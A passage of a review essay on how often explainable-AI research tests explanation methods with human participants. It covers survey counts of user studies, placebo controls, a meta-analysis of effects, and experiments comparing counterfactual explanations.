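Papers that apply an existing method are a harder case. *What's meant by explainable model* (2023) points out that many authors run a popular XAI library on their model and call the result an "explainable model" without any evaluation. The paper argues that they should evaluate the explanations in their own application, because explanation methods vary in quality and explain a model only partially. Suppose a hospital team trains a model to predict infections, runs an off-the-shelf explanation method on it, and writes that doctors can now understand the predictions.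 The team should support that claim about doctors with some evidence. Unlike the designer of a new method, it might be able to cite an earlier user study of the same method on a similar task.

Applied papers belong in the denominator if the question is how often researchers make unsupported claims about people, but not if it is how often designers test what they propose. Suh and colleagues' broad collection suits the first question better, although it also includes papers that make no claim about people. For the second question, the denominator should include only papers that propose a method for people to use, and the numerator should count only tests of that method.

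### The share among methods meant for people

No survey has counted exactly these papers, but Nauta and colleagues come close. The 312 papers they counted all introduce a method, and about 20% include a user study. Some of these methods were probably meant only for studying models. If a quarter of them were, and none of that quarter had a user study, the share for the rest would be about 27%. Keane and colleagues found user studies in 25 of 100 papers on counterfactual methods, which is between these two figures.

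The results of Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest a lower share. The language model classified 77% of the papers as mainly proposing a new method. If all the user studies were in those papers, 14% of the method papers had one, but if user studies were equally common in the other papers, the share would be 11%, the same as for all papers. Excluding methods not meant for people would raise either figure, though probably not by much. The same calculation gives at most 25% for CVPR and 30% for ACL, from very small samples.

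Together, these counts suggest that roughly 10% to 30% of papers that propose a method for people to use include a user study. The lower part of the range fits the large machine learning conferences best, and the share is probably higher in human-computer interaction and in research on robots. Suh and colleagues' 0.7% falls far below the range because their search missed many user studies and their total included many papers that proposed no method.

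## Whether the share of user studies is falling

Keane and colleagues claimed that user studies of counterfactual explanations were rare and that, as the area expanded exponentially, "the relative proportion of user studies is decreasing". The claim covers the years up to early 2021. The proportion can fall even if the number of user studies rises.

Suppose researchers publish 10 papers on counterfactual explanations in one year, four of them with a user study, and a few years later publish 80, 16 of them with a user study. The number of user studies has quadrupled, but their share has halved, from 40% to 20%. A psychologist looking for evidence about how people use counterfactuals has many more studies to draw on, but a bank that picks a method from the newest papers is less likely to find that anyone has tested it on people.

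### The graph behind the claim

Keane and colleagues support the claim only with a graph that shows, for each year from 2016 to 2021, the number of papers they surveyed, user studies, and preprints on the subject. They give no figures for single years in the text and report no statistical test, and their 2021 data cover only part of the year.

A graph of counts is a poor way to show a falling share. If papers rise from 10 to 50 and user studies from 2 to 10, the gap grows from 8 to 40, although the share stays at 20%. The caption also labels the first series both as counterfactual methods and as all papers. If the series contains only methods, it is the wrong denominator for the share, because some papers with user studies did not test a method of their own.

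The yearly shares can be estimated from the preprint's tagged bibliography. The table counts entries tagged as a method or a user study, and leaves out reviews and entries marked as not about counterfactuals.

| Year | Tagged papers | With a user study | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 2018 | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| 2019 | 22 | 9 | 41% |
| 2020 | 52 | 15 | 29% |
| Early 2021 | 9 | 2 | 22% |

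The number of user studies rose every full year. Their share of papers doubled between 2018 and 2019, then fell from 41% in 2019 to 28% (17 of 61 papers) in the period after. The claim of a decline depends on that fall. If three of the nine papers with user studies in 2019 had not included one, that year's share would have been 27% and there would have been no fall. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, a difference this large would still occur by chance about one time in four.

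The tags are also incomplete. The table and six older papers account for 101 of the 117 papers in the survey. If the missing 16 all came from 2019 and had no user study, that year's share would drop to 24%, and the share would rise after 2019 rather than fall. If they instead all came from 2020 or early 2021, the later share would be 22% and the fall would be steeper.

Including the six older papers, published between 2003 and 2014, would also make the fall look steeper, because five of them have a user study. But four of those five share a co-author, Pádraig Cunningham, and a few old papers that people still cite are not a fair sample of the research done at the time.

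A decline among papers that propose a method would matter more to anyone choosing between methods. According to the tags, designers tested their own method in five of 18 such papers from 2019 and four of 48 later ones, but the tags miss many of the tests. Correcting them with the examples that Keane and colleagues name in the text gives six of 18 (33%) and seven of 51 (14%). Eight of the 25 papers they counted remain untraced. If all eight were among the 51 later papers, the later share would be 29%, not far below the 33% for 2019.

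The share of user studies may be falling, but the evidence is weak. The number of user studies of counterfactuals clearly rose up to 2020, but their share varied too much, and was based on too few papers, to show a trend.

### Explainable AI as a whole up to 2020

Nauta and colleagues have better data for the same period, though their data cover explanation methods of all kinds. Of the papers they collected that introduce a method, 22% had a user study, and the share stayed at around 20% from 2016 to 2020. They left 2014 and 2015 out of the yearly comparison because they had only five and three papers from those years. The number of papers grew, with large jumps in 2018 and 2020, so the number of user studies must have grown at about the same rate.

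Other kinds of evaluation became more common. Nauta and colleagues report that the share of papers with a quantitative evaluation rose slightly, while the share that offered only hand-picked examples fell. Keane and colleagues remark that recent papers on counterfactual methods were more likely to compare methods and that many groups had made their code public, but they give no yearly figures. Most of these comparisons probably relied on computed scores, so designers were checking their methods more often without involving people more often.

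Over a longer period, the share of user studies seems to have risen. Nunes and Jannach, in *A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations in decision support* (2020), reviewed work since 1990 on explanations in expert systems, recommender systems and similar tools. Only 21.5% of the studies that proposed a technique or tool evaluated its explanations beyond a toy example. The figure was a little over a third for studies from 2010 onwards, so it must have been below 21.5% before then. These figures include every kind of evaluation, but user studies were the most common.

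### Growth since 2021

User studies have multiplied since Keane and colleagues finished counting. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, collected 220 papers with XAI user studies. Six came out in 2018, 19 in 2019, 46 in 2020 and 84 in 2021, with another 60 by July 2022. (They describe the rise from 46 to 84 as almost 50%, but it is 83%.)

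Reviews of narrower topics show the same growth. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) covers 52 publications on user studies of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model. The publications date from 2016 to 2024, and most appeared after 2020. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) covers 82 papers, 80 of them from 2019 or later.

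None of these three reviews gives the total number of XAI papers per year, so they can't show whether the share with user studies rose. The user study was the main contribution in about half of the saliency-map publications, and the rest added one to a technical innovation. Surveys that look only at papers introducing a method would miss many of the publications that are mainly user studies. If researchers are increasingly running user studies in separate papers, the share among method papers could stay flat even as researchers test more of the methods.

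Kim, Maathuis and Sent (2024), in *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, report both numbers for each year. They searched for abstracts that mention explainable AI together with a word such as "trust" or "understandable", then kept the papers with a suitable user study.

| Year | Papers found | Papers kept | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 58 | 1 | 1.7% |
| 2020 | 138 | 4 | 2.9% |
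| 2021 | 291 | 20 | 6.9% |
| 2022 | 493 | 20 | 4.1% |
| 2023, to mid-November | 637 | 28 | 4.4% |

Kim and colleagues kept five of the 234 papers they found from up to 2020 (2.1%) and 68 of the 1,421 from 2021 on (4.8%). The share roughly doubled, but it was lower in 2022 and 2023 than in 2021. Five papers are very few to measure a rise from, and neither the rise nor the later drop is large enough to rule out chance. Kim and colleagues take the fact that 93% of the papers they kept date from 2021 or later as a sign that testing explanations on users is relatively recent. But 86% of all the papers they found also date from 2021 or later, so most of the 93% reflects the growth of the field.

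The percentages in the table are low because Kim and colleagues excluded work on images, robots and chatbots, as well as any user study that showed participants only one condition. These exclusions would not affect the trend if the excluded work made up the same proportion of the field every year. But if image papers became less common, the share would rise even with no change in how often researchers ran user studies.

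Between 2019 and 2021, the number of user-study papers that Peters and Carman collected grew 4.4-fold, while the number of XAI papers that Kim and colleagues found grew fivefold. The comparison is rough because the searches used different terms and databases, so the small difference in growth means little. The figures suggest that user studies were growing at about the same rate as the field.

Greater awareness of the problem doesn't seem to have changed the share of user studies much. Suh and colleagues note that the 2017 survey by Miller and colleagues gained about 15 citations in 2018 and 2019, and about 100 in 2023 and 2024. Of the 253 papers that Suh and colleagues examined by hand, only 11 cited the survey. Six of these 11 tested their method on people, about the same rate as among the rest.

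Nobody appears to have repeated the count for counterfactual explanations, and later papers still quote the 2021 survey. Delaney and colleagues wrote in 2022 that user testing had not kept up with rapid advances in algorithms, but they had no newer figures. New experiments have appeared since, including two from 2023, with more than 330 participants in total, that *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* cites, but it is unknown whether they have kept pace with new methods.

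### Why 22% and then 11% is not a decline

The share of papers with user studies seems to have halved between two of the larger surveys, but this may not be a real trend. Nauta and colleagues found user studies in 22% of the 2014–2020 papers they reviewed. Moshkovitz and colleagues found them in 11% of the papers they reviewed, most of which came out in 2023 and 2024.

However, the first survey covers twelve conferences and the second only three of them, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Suppose that half of the papers in the first survey came from these three conferences and that 11% of them had a user study, compared with 33% of the papers from the other nine. The first survey would then report 22%, even if the share at the three conferences has not changed since. These proportions are invented, but the higher shares that Moshkovitz and colleagues found at CVPR and ACL, two of the other nine conferences,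 also suggest that user studies are less common at the three.

The subject matter has also changed. In the later survey, 31% of the papers covered concept-based explanations. This category includes sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to find a model's internal features and which became popular only after the earlier survey ended. An increase in papers that study models for their own sake would lower the overall share of papers with user studies, even if researchers who design methods for people ran such studies as often as before.

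The two surveys also used different counting methods. Nauta and colleagues ignored appendices and left out papers that introduce no method, while the later survey used a language model instead of human readers. The difference between the two figures could still reflect a real decline at the machine learning conferences.

### What would settle the question

Nauta and colleagues have put their labelled papers online, so a first check would take little work. Someone could calculate the share of papers with user studies at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR alone up to 2020, then apply the same rules to later papers from those conferences. That would show whether the drop to 11% is real, at least at the venues where user studies seem to be least common.

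To fully establish whether the share of user studies in explainable AI is falling, researchers would need a random sample of papers from each year since 2016, drawn from a fixed list of venues that includes conferences on human-computer interaction. Two people would read each paper in full, including appendices, and record whether it proposes a method for people to use, whether it tests that method with people, and whether it compares the method with a rival in a user study. They would also need to search for later user studies of each method, covering the same number of years after each method's publication. Otherwise, the newest methods would look neglected only because there had been less time to test them.

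To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of user studies from 30% to 20%, the readers would need a sample of about 290 papers from the earlier years and 290 from the later ones. Sampling would not work for the early years of counterfactual research, because the bibliography of Keane and colleagues lists only 34 relevant papers from 2016 to 2019. The readers would have to find every counterfactual paper from those years, and even then a handful of user studies would determine whether the share appeared to rise or fall.

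## What a user study can establish and where most fall short

The case for user studies starts from what explanation methods are for. Pičulin and colleagues argue that user studies are key to knowing what a method is worth, because explainable AI exists to meet society's needs. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. Designers build explanation methods to serve people.
2. Whether a method serves people is a fact about those people.
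3. Nobody has shown that computed scores track that fact.
4. Therefore, nobody knows that a method works until someone has tested it on people.

### How well the argument holds up

The argument doesn't cover methods that only help researchers study a network's internals. For other methods, Jessica Hullman complains in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* that the field has never done a good job of establishing what an explanation should do. Hullman, Ziyang Guo and Berk Ustun want designers to name a decision that the explanation will improve. Designers would have to state which actions a person can choose from, which unknown fact determines the better action, and how to score the choice. The refused loan applicant, for example, has to choose between waiting for a raise and looking for a better-paid job, without knowing which change would satisfy the bank.

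A scoring rule can leave out things that matter. One reader of Hullman's post imagines approving a loan applicant whom the model had rejected, after learning from an explanation that the model had marked the applicant down because trans people have less job security. If the score counts only correct predictions of repayment, the explanation may have made the decision worse, though many people would still say it had served its purpose.

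Before running a study, researchers can calculate the most that explanations could improve decisions on a task. Suppose 95% of a bank's applicants repay, so a loan officer who approves everyone is right 95% of the time, and the best possible use of the files would raise this to 96%. Explanations of individual cases can then add at most one percentage point to the accuracy of approving everyone. Hullman recommends checking for such a small margin before recruiting participants, because researchers would learn little about the explanations from a study on such a task.

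But calculation can't show that people will benefit. Most explanation methods compute their output from the input and the model's prediction, so a perfectly rational decision-maker who has the input and knows how inputs relate to outcomes in general learns nothing from the explanation. Hullman concludes that such explanations can help only because people are imperfect and overlook information they have. How much they overlook, and whether an explanation makes up for it, depends on the people. The refused applicant, by contrast, has never seen the bank's model, so a counterfactual gives her new information about it, but she still has to understand and act on that information.

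If a computed score reliably predicted how well people perform with an explanation method, designers could use it instead of many user studies. So far, according to the review *How explainable AI affects human performance*, computed scores for saliency maps typically disagree with the results of user studies. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that researchers had assumed more accurate explanations produce better understanding, but had not tested this in an experiment with controlled levels of accuracy.

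A good result for one explanation method is some evidence for similar methods, but not enough to skip testing them. Of the 68 user studies in the saliency-map review, 38 used more than one version of the maps. Performance differed between versions in 18 of these studies and did not differ in nine. The other 11 did not compare them.

Many designers seem to think it is obvious that their explanations are clear. Suh and colleagues found that papers without human tests often implied that a method was intuitively clear because its explanations were short or in plain language. They compare such an explanation to a signal that somebody sends without checking whether anyone received it.

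### Satisfying explanations that are false

The main objection to relying on user studies is that an explanation can satisfy people while misdescribing the model. For example, a bank's model might refuse people mainly because of their postcode, while an explanation method wrongly reports that income counted most. Applicants would probably find this explanation clear and reasonable, and might find the truth bizarre. They can't look inside the model, so their ratings would favour the false explanation. A designer who kept whichever version people liked best would end up with explanations that match what people already believe. On this view, designers must first check that an explanation is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what the model did, because no user study can establish this.

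There is good evidence that people's approval of an explanation is a poor guide to its usefulness. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a retrospective by a team at Oregon State University, reports that simple heatmaps often made people trust a network more but did not improve their predictions of its output, and sometimes made those predictions worse. The saliency-map review describes experiments in which the maps led people to agree with incorrect predictions, and one in which medical experts saw disease in normal images.

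Good performance on a task doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful to the program either. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught people chess tactics using moves recommended by a computer, but wrote the explanations themselves, for example "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." The sentence is true of the position, but it doesn't describe how the program chose the move. This omission hardly matters to someone learning chess, but it would matter a great deal to an auditor, or to an applicant who wants to contest a refusal.

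User studies are not enough on their own, but designers still need them. A faithfulness test compares the explanation with the model, while a user study compares people who have the explanation with people who don't. An explanation can pass either test and fail the other. A printout of every weight in a bank's loan model would be perfectly faithful but useless to an applicant. Even a short, true counterfactual can mislead her. If she reads that $5,000 more income would have got her the loan, she may conclude that only income counts, when six more months in her job would also have been enough. A user study that asked her what else would have worked would reveal this mistake, but a faithfulness test would not.

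User studies can sometimes expose an unfaithful explanation. In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) trained a model to tell apart two kinds of artificial animal built from blocks. They measured which attributes the model relied on by changing one attribute at a time, then asked participants which attributes were relevant and checked their answers against those measurements. Some participants who saw counterfactual images wrongly said that the background mattered. A second network confirmed that the background had changed slightly in those images, so the participants' error pointed to a real flaw in the explanations.

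However, this only worked because the researchers already knew how the model behaved. Otherwise, they could not have marked the answers. A wrong answer alone also doesn't show whether the explanation was false or the participant misread it, so designers should first check that explanations are faithful to the model. This also avoids running user studies on wrong explanations.

### Why a no-explanation control is not enough

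Suppose a designer tests a new counterfactual method with four groups of refused loan applicants, who have to say whether particular changes to their file would have got them the loan. The results in the table are invented.

| What the group sees | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The decision only | 50% |
| The decision and a placebo explanation | 56% |
| The decision and a counterfactual from the new method | 70% |
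| The decision and the nearest unlike neighbour | 70% |

If the designer had run only the new method and the no-explanation control, the paper would report a gain of 20 points. The placebo might read, "We assessed your application against our lending criteria." People who read it do six points better than the control group even though it contains no information about the decision, perhaps because seeing a reason makes them think about the question for longer. Only the other 14 points come from the counterfactual's content. The new method also does no better than looking up a similar applicant who got the loan. Comparing it with the control group shows that some explanation helps, but not that this method is a good one.

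Shymanski and colleagues ran an experiment comparing explanations of chess moves with placebos. They recruited online workers who knew the rules of chess and gave them up to ten practice puzzles, with recommended moves after mistakes, then five test puzzles without help. One group saw only the recommended moves. Another also saw placebos such as "This move is the most advantageous," and a third saw explanations that named the tactic. Participants scored higher for using fewer moves and less time. A solution in the minimum two moves would score 0.129 if it took 30 seconds and 0.102 if it took 48.

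| Group | Average score in practice | Average score in the test |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Placebo | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Explanation that named the tactic | 0.126 | 0.129 |

During practice, the placebo group did significantly better than the group without explanations, so a researcher who stopped there might have concluded that the placebos worked. In the test, the people who had learned the tactics did significantly better than the placebo group, but not significantly better than the group without explanations.

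In the survey, participants in all three groups were about equally satisfied, and they did not rate the real explanations as more informative than the placebos. Shymanski and colleagues had predicted that even a placebo would satisfy people more than no explanation, but their data did not support this. They cite an earlier small experiment with a nutrition app, in which placebos raised trust about as much as real explanations. Their own evidence is limited because they discarded 44% of the test attempts as incomplete, too slow or too full of mistakes, which left 20 to 25 people per group. If the explanations affected who gave up, the remaining groups were no longer comparable.

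The choice of baseline matters as much as the presence of a placebo. Sixt and colleagues gave one group only a grid of images sorted by the model's output. This group judged 81% of the attributes correctly, compared with 85% for participants given counterfactuals, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Weak baselines make explanations look more useful. In the saliency-map review, the studies that reported benefits for simple image classification had compared participants' performance using the maps with chance. In one of them, participants had to choose between classes with labels such as "class 1" and "class 2", so the maps were their only clue.

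### The quality of existing studies

Most of the user studies in the 607 papers that Pičulin and colleagues examined had serious weaknesses. They were hard to reproduce, did not discuss their limitations, or lacked a baseline or a placebo. Most also used participants and settings that had little in common with those the methods were designed for.

A more realistic study takes a lot of cooperation. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) describes one that researchers ran with the company Feedzai, in which professional fraud analysts reviewed past online transactions and the researchers knew which were fraudulent. Popular explanation methods did not improve the analysts' performance over a baseline without explanations. In the saliency-map review, by contrast, at least 62% of the studies used laypeople and only 9% used experts in the subject of the images.

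Peters and Carman reviewed 220 papers and found that 194 (88%) gave no reason for their sample size. Of the 126 purely quantitative studies, 111 reported no power analysis, which calculates how many participants a study needs to have a good chance of detecting an effect of a given size. A study without one may still be large enough, but readers can't tell whether a finding of "no difference" means that the explanation had no effect or that the sample was too small.

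Peters and Carman also found that 150 papers (68%) contained conclusions that went beyond the people studied. Their criterion was strict, because a single broad sentence was enough, such as one stating that "people prefer" a kind of explanation rather than that "participants preferred" it. The problem in some of the 150 papers may therefore be only loose wording.

Peters and Carman also found that papers with broad conclusions did not have significantly larger samples. That result is fragile, since the difference became significant when they excluded 14 papers that had not been peer reviewed. A more worrying finding is that 107 of the 152 papers that presented their participants as lay users gave no sign that the researchers had asked about technical experience, which is known to affect how people respond to explanations.

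Papers often omit basic details too. Besides the 13 papers that gave no number of participants, Suh and colleagues found three that gave only an approximate number. They also found many that did not report participants' expertise or whether participants knew the researchers.

Delaney and colleagues repeat Keane and colleagues' complaint about samples and statistics in studies of counterfactual methods, also without giving counts, and add that many studies used unbalanced test materials. In the saliency-map review, only 53% of the studies reported a statistical analysis of people's performance. Poor statistics are common in XAI user studies, but nobody has measured how common they are in studies of counterfactuals.

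### What the pooled results show

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 33 experiments from 27 articles. In each experiment, people had to classify something correctly, and a control group worked either alone or with AI predictions without explanations. Haag's search found 235 reports of experiments that measured performance with a relevant type of explanation, but Haag excluded 82 of them, more than a third, because they had no such control group.

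The effects in the table are differences between group averages, divided by the typical spread of individual scores (the standard deviation).

| Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no help | 0.52 |
| AI with explanations against AI alone | 0.09 |
| – studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 |
| – studies with some concerns about bias | 0.11 |
| – studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 |
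| – feature-importance explanations | 0.11 |
| – example-based explanations | 0.07 |
| – counterfactual explanations | −0.02 |

The effect of 0.52 comes from about 4,589 participants, but it combines the benefit of the AI's predictions with that of the explanations. Only the comparison with AI predictions alone, which involved 7,706 participants, isolates what the explanations add. That effect was 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with explanations would outscore a randomly chosen person without them about 52.5% of the time. Without the studies at high risk of bias, the effect drops to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant.

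Most user studies have too few participants to reliably detect an effect this small. A researcher would need about 1,900 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 50 people per group, the chance would be about 7%.

The apparently discouraging result for counterfactuals is very uncertain. Its confidence interval runs from −0.26 to 0.21, so the effect could be a modest benefit or a modest harm, and the three types of explanation did not differ significantly. Haag also counted anchor explanations as counterfactuals, although these list changes that would leave the prediction the same. More importantly, the participants were trying to classify cases correctly with an AI's help. The experiments don't apply to an applicant who wants to know how to get a loan next time, because that is a different task.

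The saliency-map review suggests that there are real differences between tasks that the average doesn't show. Of its 68 studies, 47 included a baseline without explanations. Of these, 55% reported benefits, 70% null results and 30% harm. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one study can report a benefit in one condition and harm in another. They don't account for the size of each effect, so they can't show whether the maps help on balance.

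The participants' task made more difference. Saliency maps most consistently helped people spot a biased or faulty model, and they also helped when people used them as feedback while learning to tell similar categories apart. They seldom helped people who were only classifying images. In one set of three experiments, participants always had to predict the model's output. The maps helped when the aim was to detect a bias or to learn the model's strategy for telling similar leaves apart, but not when it was to understand why the model confused similar images.

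Haag's meta-analysis left out most of the tasks on which saliency maps did well. It excluded experiments in which people predicted a model's output and experiments in which people saw the explanation only after the task, as feedback. These exclusions made the remaining experiments easier to compare, but they also mean that the 0.09 measures how much explanations help with classification, not their value in general.

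Some null results reflect the task rather than the explanation. The Oregon State team showed people explanations while they sorted images of breast cancer cells into four categories. After a little practice, non-experts did almost as well as the network, so the explanations had nothing to improve. On a harder task, telling apart five similar kinds of seagull, explanations raised accuracy from 56% to 72%.

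### Why researchers skip user studies

User studies can be inexpensive. Sixt and colleagues spent about £5,000 on their whole project, including pilot studies, software licences and two experiments with 290 participants in total. They estimate that repeating the experiments would cost about £2,500, and that comparing a single method with their baseline would cost £1,400. At about £8.60 per participant, a study with the roughly 3,800 people needed to detect an effect of 0.09 would cost about £33,000.

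The work may be a bigger obstacle than the money. Sixt and colleagues refined their design in more than ten pilot studies and produced three tutorial videos. They replaced 208 respondents who dropped out, ran out of time, skipped a video or failed the comprehension questions, then excluded another 55 whose written answers were careless or showed that they had misunderstood the task. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* points out that designers may want to try thousands of settings, so they need computed scores during development. They can't run a study like this for each version. This justifies postponing a user study until the method is finished, but not omitting it.

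Publication incentives also discourage testing. The Oregon State team contrasts computer science with medicine, where small drug trials lead to larger ones and researchers also publish failures. They write that the publishing culture in computer science often discourages large user studies of existing methods, especially unsuccessful studies, because such papers contain no new method. Srinivas reports in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* that most of the conference papers Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed propose new methods, and very few deal with applications or evaluation. A designer who runs a user study therefore risks a disappointing result and gains little if a paper with only computed scores would have been accepted.

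Haag looked for one common sign that researchers leave failures unpublished, larger effects in small studies than in big ones, and found none. But the test can only use published experiments, so it can't show how often designers avoid a bad result by not testing their method on people at all.

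## What experiments comparing counterfactual explanations found

Most experiments on counterfactual explanations either compare them with another type of explanation or vary one property, such as how many features change. Very few test two published algorithms against each other; only seven of the 100 method papers reviewed by Keane and colleagues did. Some experiments measured how well people did a task and others asked for their opinion of the explanations, and the two kinds of result often conflict.

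### Counterfactuals against other types of explanation

Lim, Dey and Avrahami ran one of the first experiments comparing counterfactual explanations in 2009, with more than 200 participants. Participants studied an artificial system that turned inputs labelled A, B and C into one of two outputs, then took a test on it. They received explanations of why the system gave an output (Why), why it did not give another (Why Not), how to get a particular output (How To), or what a particular change would do (What If).

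Later papers disagree about what Lim and colleagues' experiment found. Keane and colleagues wrote that all four types of explanation improved performance over no explanation, but *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* reports that the What If group did no better than the control group. Lim and colleagues' title, *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems*, fits the second account better. It is also unclear which type was counterfactual, since Warren and colleagues pick What If and Delaney and colleagues pick Why Not. "If you earned $5,000 more, you would have got the loan" answers a Why Not or How To question at least as well as a What If question, so the experiment is weak evidence about counterfactual explanations as the term is now used.

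Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, asked people to judge the fairness of a model that predicted reoffending. One of their four explanation styles showed how an input would have to change to alter the prediction. According to Warren and colleagues' summary, this style helped people most in spotting individual cases the model had treated unfairly. Delaney and colleagues caution that the experiment used few test cases.

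Van der Waa and colleagues (2021) tested contrastive explanations in a simulated app that advised people with diabetes on insulin doses. One group saw contrastive rules, another saw contrastive examples, and a control group saw only the advice. Neither type of explanation made people better at predicting the app's advice, and people tended to follow the advice even when it was wrong. Those who saw the rules nevertheless reported understanding the app better.

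Warren and colleagues measured both performance and opinion in an experiment with 127 participants. A simulated app judged whether drivers were over the alcohol limit, based on their weight, gender, units drunk, drinking time and whether they had eaten. Participants first guessed the app's verdict on 40 drivers, and after each guess saw the right answer with their group's explanation. For example, the counterfactual group saw that John would have been within the limit if he had drunk three units instead of four, while the causal group saw only that he was over it because he drank four. Participants then judged 40 new drivers without feedback.

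| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction (out of 40) | Trust (out of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal explanation | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Outcome only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group got significantly more cases right than the group that saw only the outcome, by about four out of 80. Its lead over the causal group was not significant, although Delaney and colleagues later cited the experiment as showing an improvement over causal explanations. People were significantly more satisfied with counterfactuals than with causal explanations, and trusted the app more, but neither group's ratings differed significantly from those of people given no explanation.

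Celar and Byrne (2023) ran four experiments with 731 participants in total, on the same drink-driving topic and the less familiar topic of chemical safety. People again rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal explanations, but again did not predict the AI's decisions any better with them. They were more accurate with counterfactuals when making their own decisions. This is the only result described so far in which counterfactuals clearly improved performance more than causal explanations did.

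People don't always prefer counterfactuals either. Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, showed 17 of their personal contacts six puzzling scenes in an automated home and office, such as a meeting room that stayed locked. Each person ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual and no explanation. Causal explanations did better under time pressure, and counterfactuals did better when they suggested something the person could do. Causal explanations scored an average of 4.24 for wording, compared with 2.94 for counterfactuals, but the two were nearly equal for content. The software produced its counterfactuals from a fixed template, so people may have disliked the clumsy sentences more than the idea. The experiment had 17 participants and didn't measure performance, so it is only weak evidence that the best type of explanation depends on the situation.

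The common assumption that counterfactuals suit the way people think therefore has some support from opinions and much less from performance.

### How many features should change

Many counterfactual methods try to change as few features as possible. Förster, Klier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable Artifical Intelligence*, had 164 people evaluate contrastive explanations from several XAI methods, and concluded that people value concreteness, coherence and relevance. Keane and colleagues report, based on this group's work, that people prefer two or three changed features. Warren and colleagues, who include Keane, put the number at three or four, apparently for the same experiment. Either way, people did not prefer the explanations that changed the fewest features.

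This result undermines the practice of always minimising the number of changes, but it only covers participants' opinions of the explanations. The explanations also came from different methods, so those with more changes may have differed in other ways. A refused loan applicant might find "$2,500 more income and three more months in your job" more believable than "$5,000 more income" because raises usually come with time, rather than because she likes longer explanations. To separate these two reasons, a researcher would have to vary the number of changes while keeping the explanations equally realistic.

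None of these experiments measured whether people perform better when a counterfactual changes two or three features instead of one. In the drink-driving experiment, every counterfactual changed one feature, and people who saw them still predicted the app's verdicts better than the control group did. Designers have started to build limits into their software. Trapp and colleagues' software, for instance, rejects any explanation that needs more than three changes, but their experiment did not test that limit.

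### Close to the original or typical of the data

A method that looks only for the closest counterfactual can return a strange one, so many designers require the counterfactual to resemble the training data. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* describes a direct test of whether this helps people learn. The researchers used an online game, which they present more fully in *Let's go to the Alien Zoo* (2023). Players feed a pack of aliens by choosing up to six leaves from each of five plants. A hidden rule determines whether the pack grows or shrinks. More of plant 2 makes it grow faster, but only if the player also picks one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four leaves of plant 5.

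The game had 12 rounds, and after every second round players saw what they should have fed the aliens instead. For one group, the computer found the smallest change to the player's choice that would have given a better result. For the other group, it could only pick from choices in the training data, so the explanation was in effect a nearest unlike neighbour. The researchers expected the second group to learn more because its examples represented the data better.

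Instead, players who saw the closest counterfactuals had larger packs by the end, although the groups started out alike. The difference was 0.7 standard deviations in round 11 and 1.1 in the last round, both significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Averaged over the whole game, the groups did not differ significantly. The researchers had excluded 26 of the 100 players for careless or suspicious responses, 10 from the group with closest counterfactuals and 16 from the other, so the remaining groups may not be fully random.

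Despite the difference in performance, both groups rated the feedback as about equally helpful and usable. They were also about equally good at naming the plants that mattered, so the more successful players had learned to feed the aliens without being able to state the rule any better. Delaney and colleagues summarise the experiment as finding no evidence that people could tell the two kinds of counterfactual apart, which is true of the ratings but leaves out the difference in performance.

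Ratings from other experiments favour counterfactuals that resemble the data. Förster, Hühn and colleagues, in *Capturing Users’ Reality*, presented a method that searches for an altered case x′ with the wanted output and the lowest value of

α · T_density(x′) + μ · T_distance(x′, x)

The first term is low when many people in the data resemble x′, the second is low when x′ is close to the original case x, and α and μ set their weights. The method can therefore produce a somewhat larger change if the result is more typical. Domnich and colleagues report that the experiment had 46 participants. According to Delaney and colleagues, people rated the new method's counterfactuals as more typical, realistic and suitable than those of Wachter and colleagues' method. Warren and colleagues instead report that people rated the new method's cases above cases assembled from random values and about as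 highly as real ones. The experiment may have included both comparisons.

Domnich and colleagues list two more user comparisons of counterfactual methods, one with 135 participants and one with 500. In the smaller one, people found explanations from CARE, a method that optimises several properties at once, more practical than those from Wachter and colleagues' method, although their views varied with the dataset.

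The closest counterfactuals did better in the game, while people's ratings favoured more typical ones. The difference may come from what was measured, performance or opinion, or from the setting. Players don't know what aliens normally eat, so a typical meal looks no more sensible to them than an unusual one, and a small change to their own choice is easier to learn from. A loan applicant knows a lot about jobs and salaries, so an unrealistic counterfactual might confuse her or make her ignore the advice. To find out, someone would have to run the same comparison in a familiar setting and measure both performance and opinion.

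Whether a counterfactual describes a better or a worse result may matter too. In AIhub's *Counterfactuals in explainable AI* (2023), Ulrike Kuhl discusses a later experiment that tested this with the same game. Players who saw a mixture of better and worse alternatives did better than players who saw only worse ones and players who saw none. A method that picks the nearest case with a different output, whether better or worse, could therefore give less useful feedback than one that takes the person's goal into account.

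### Which features should change

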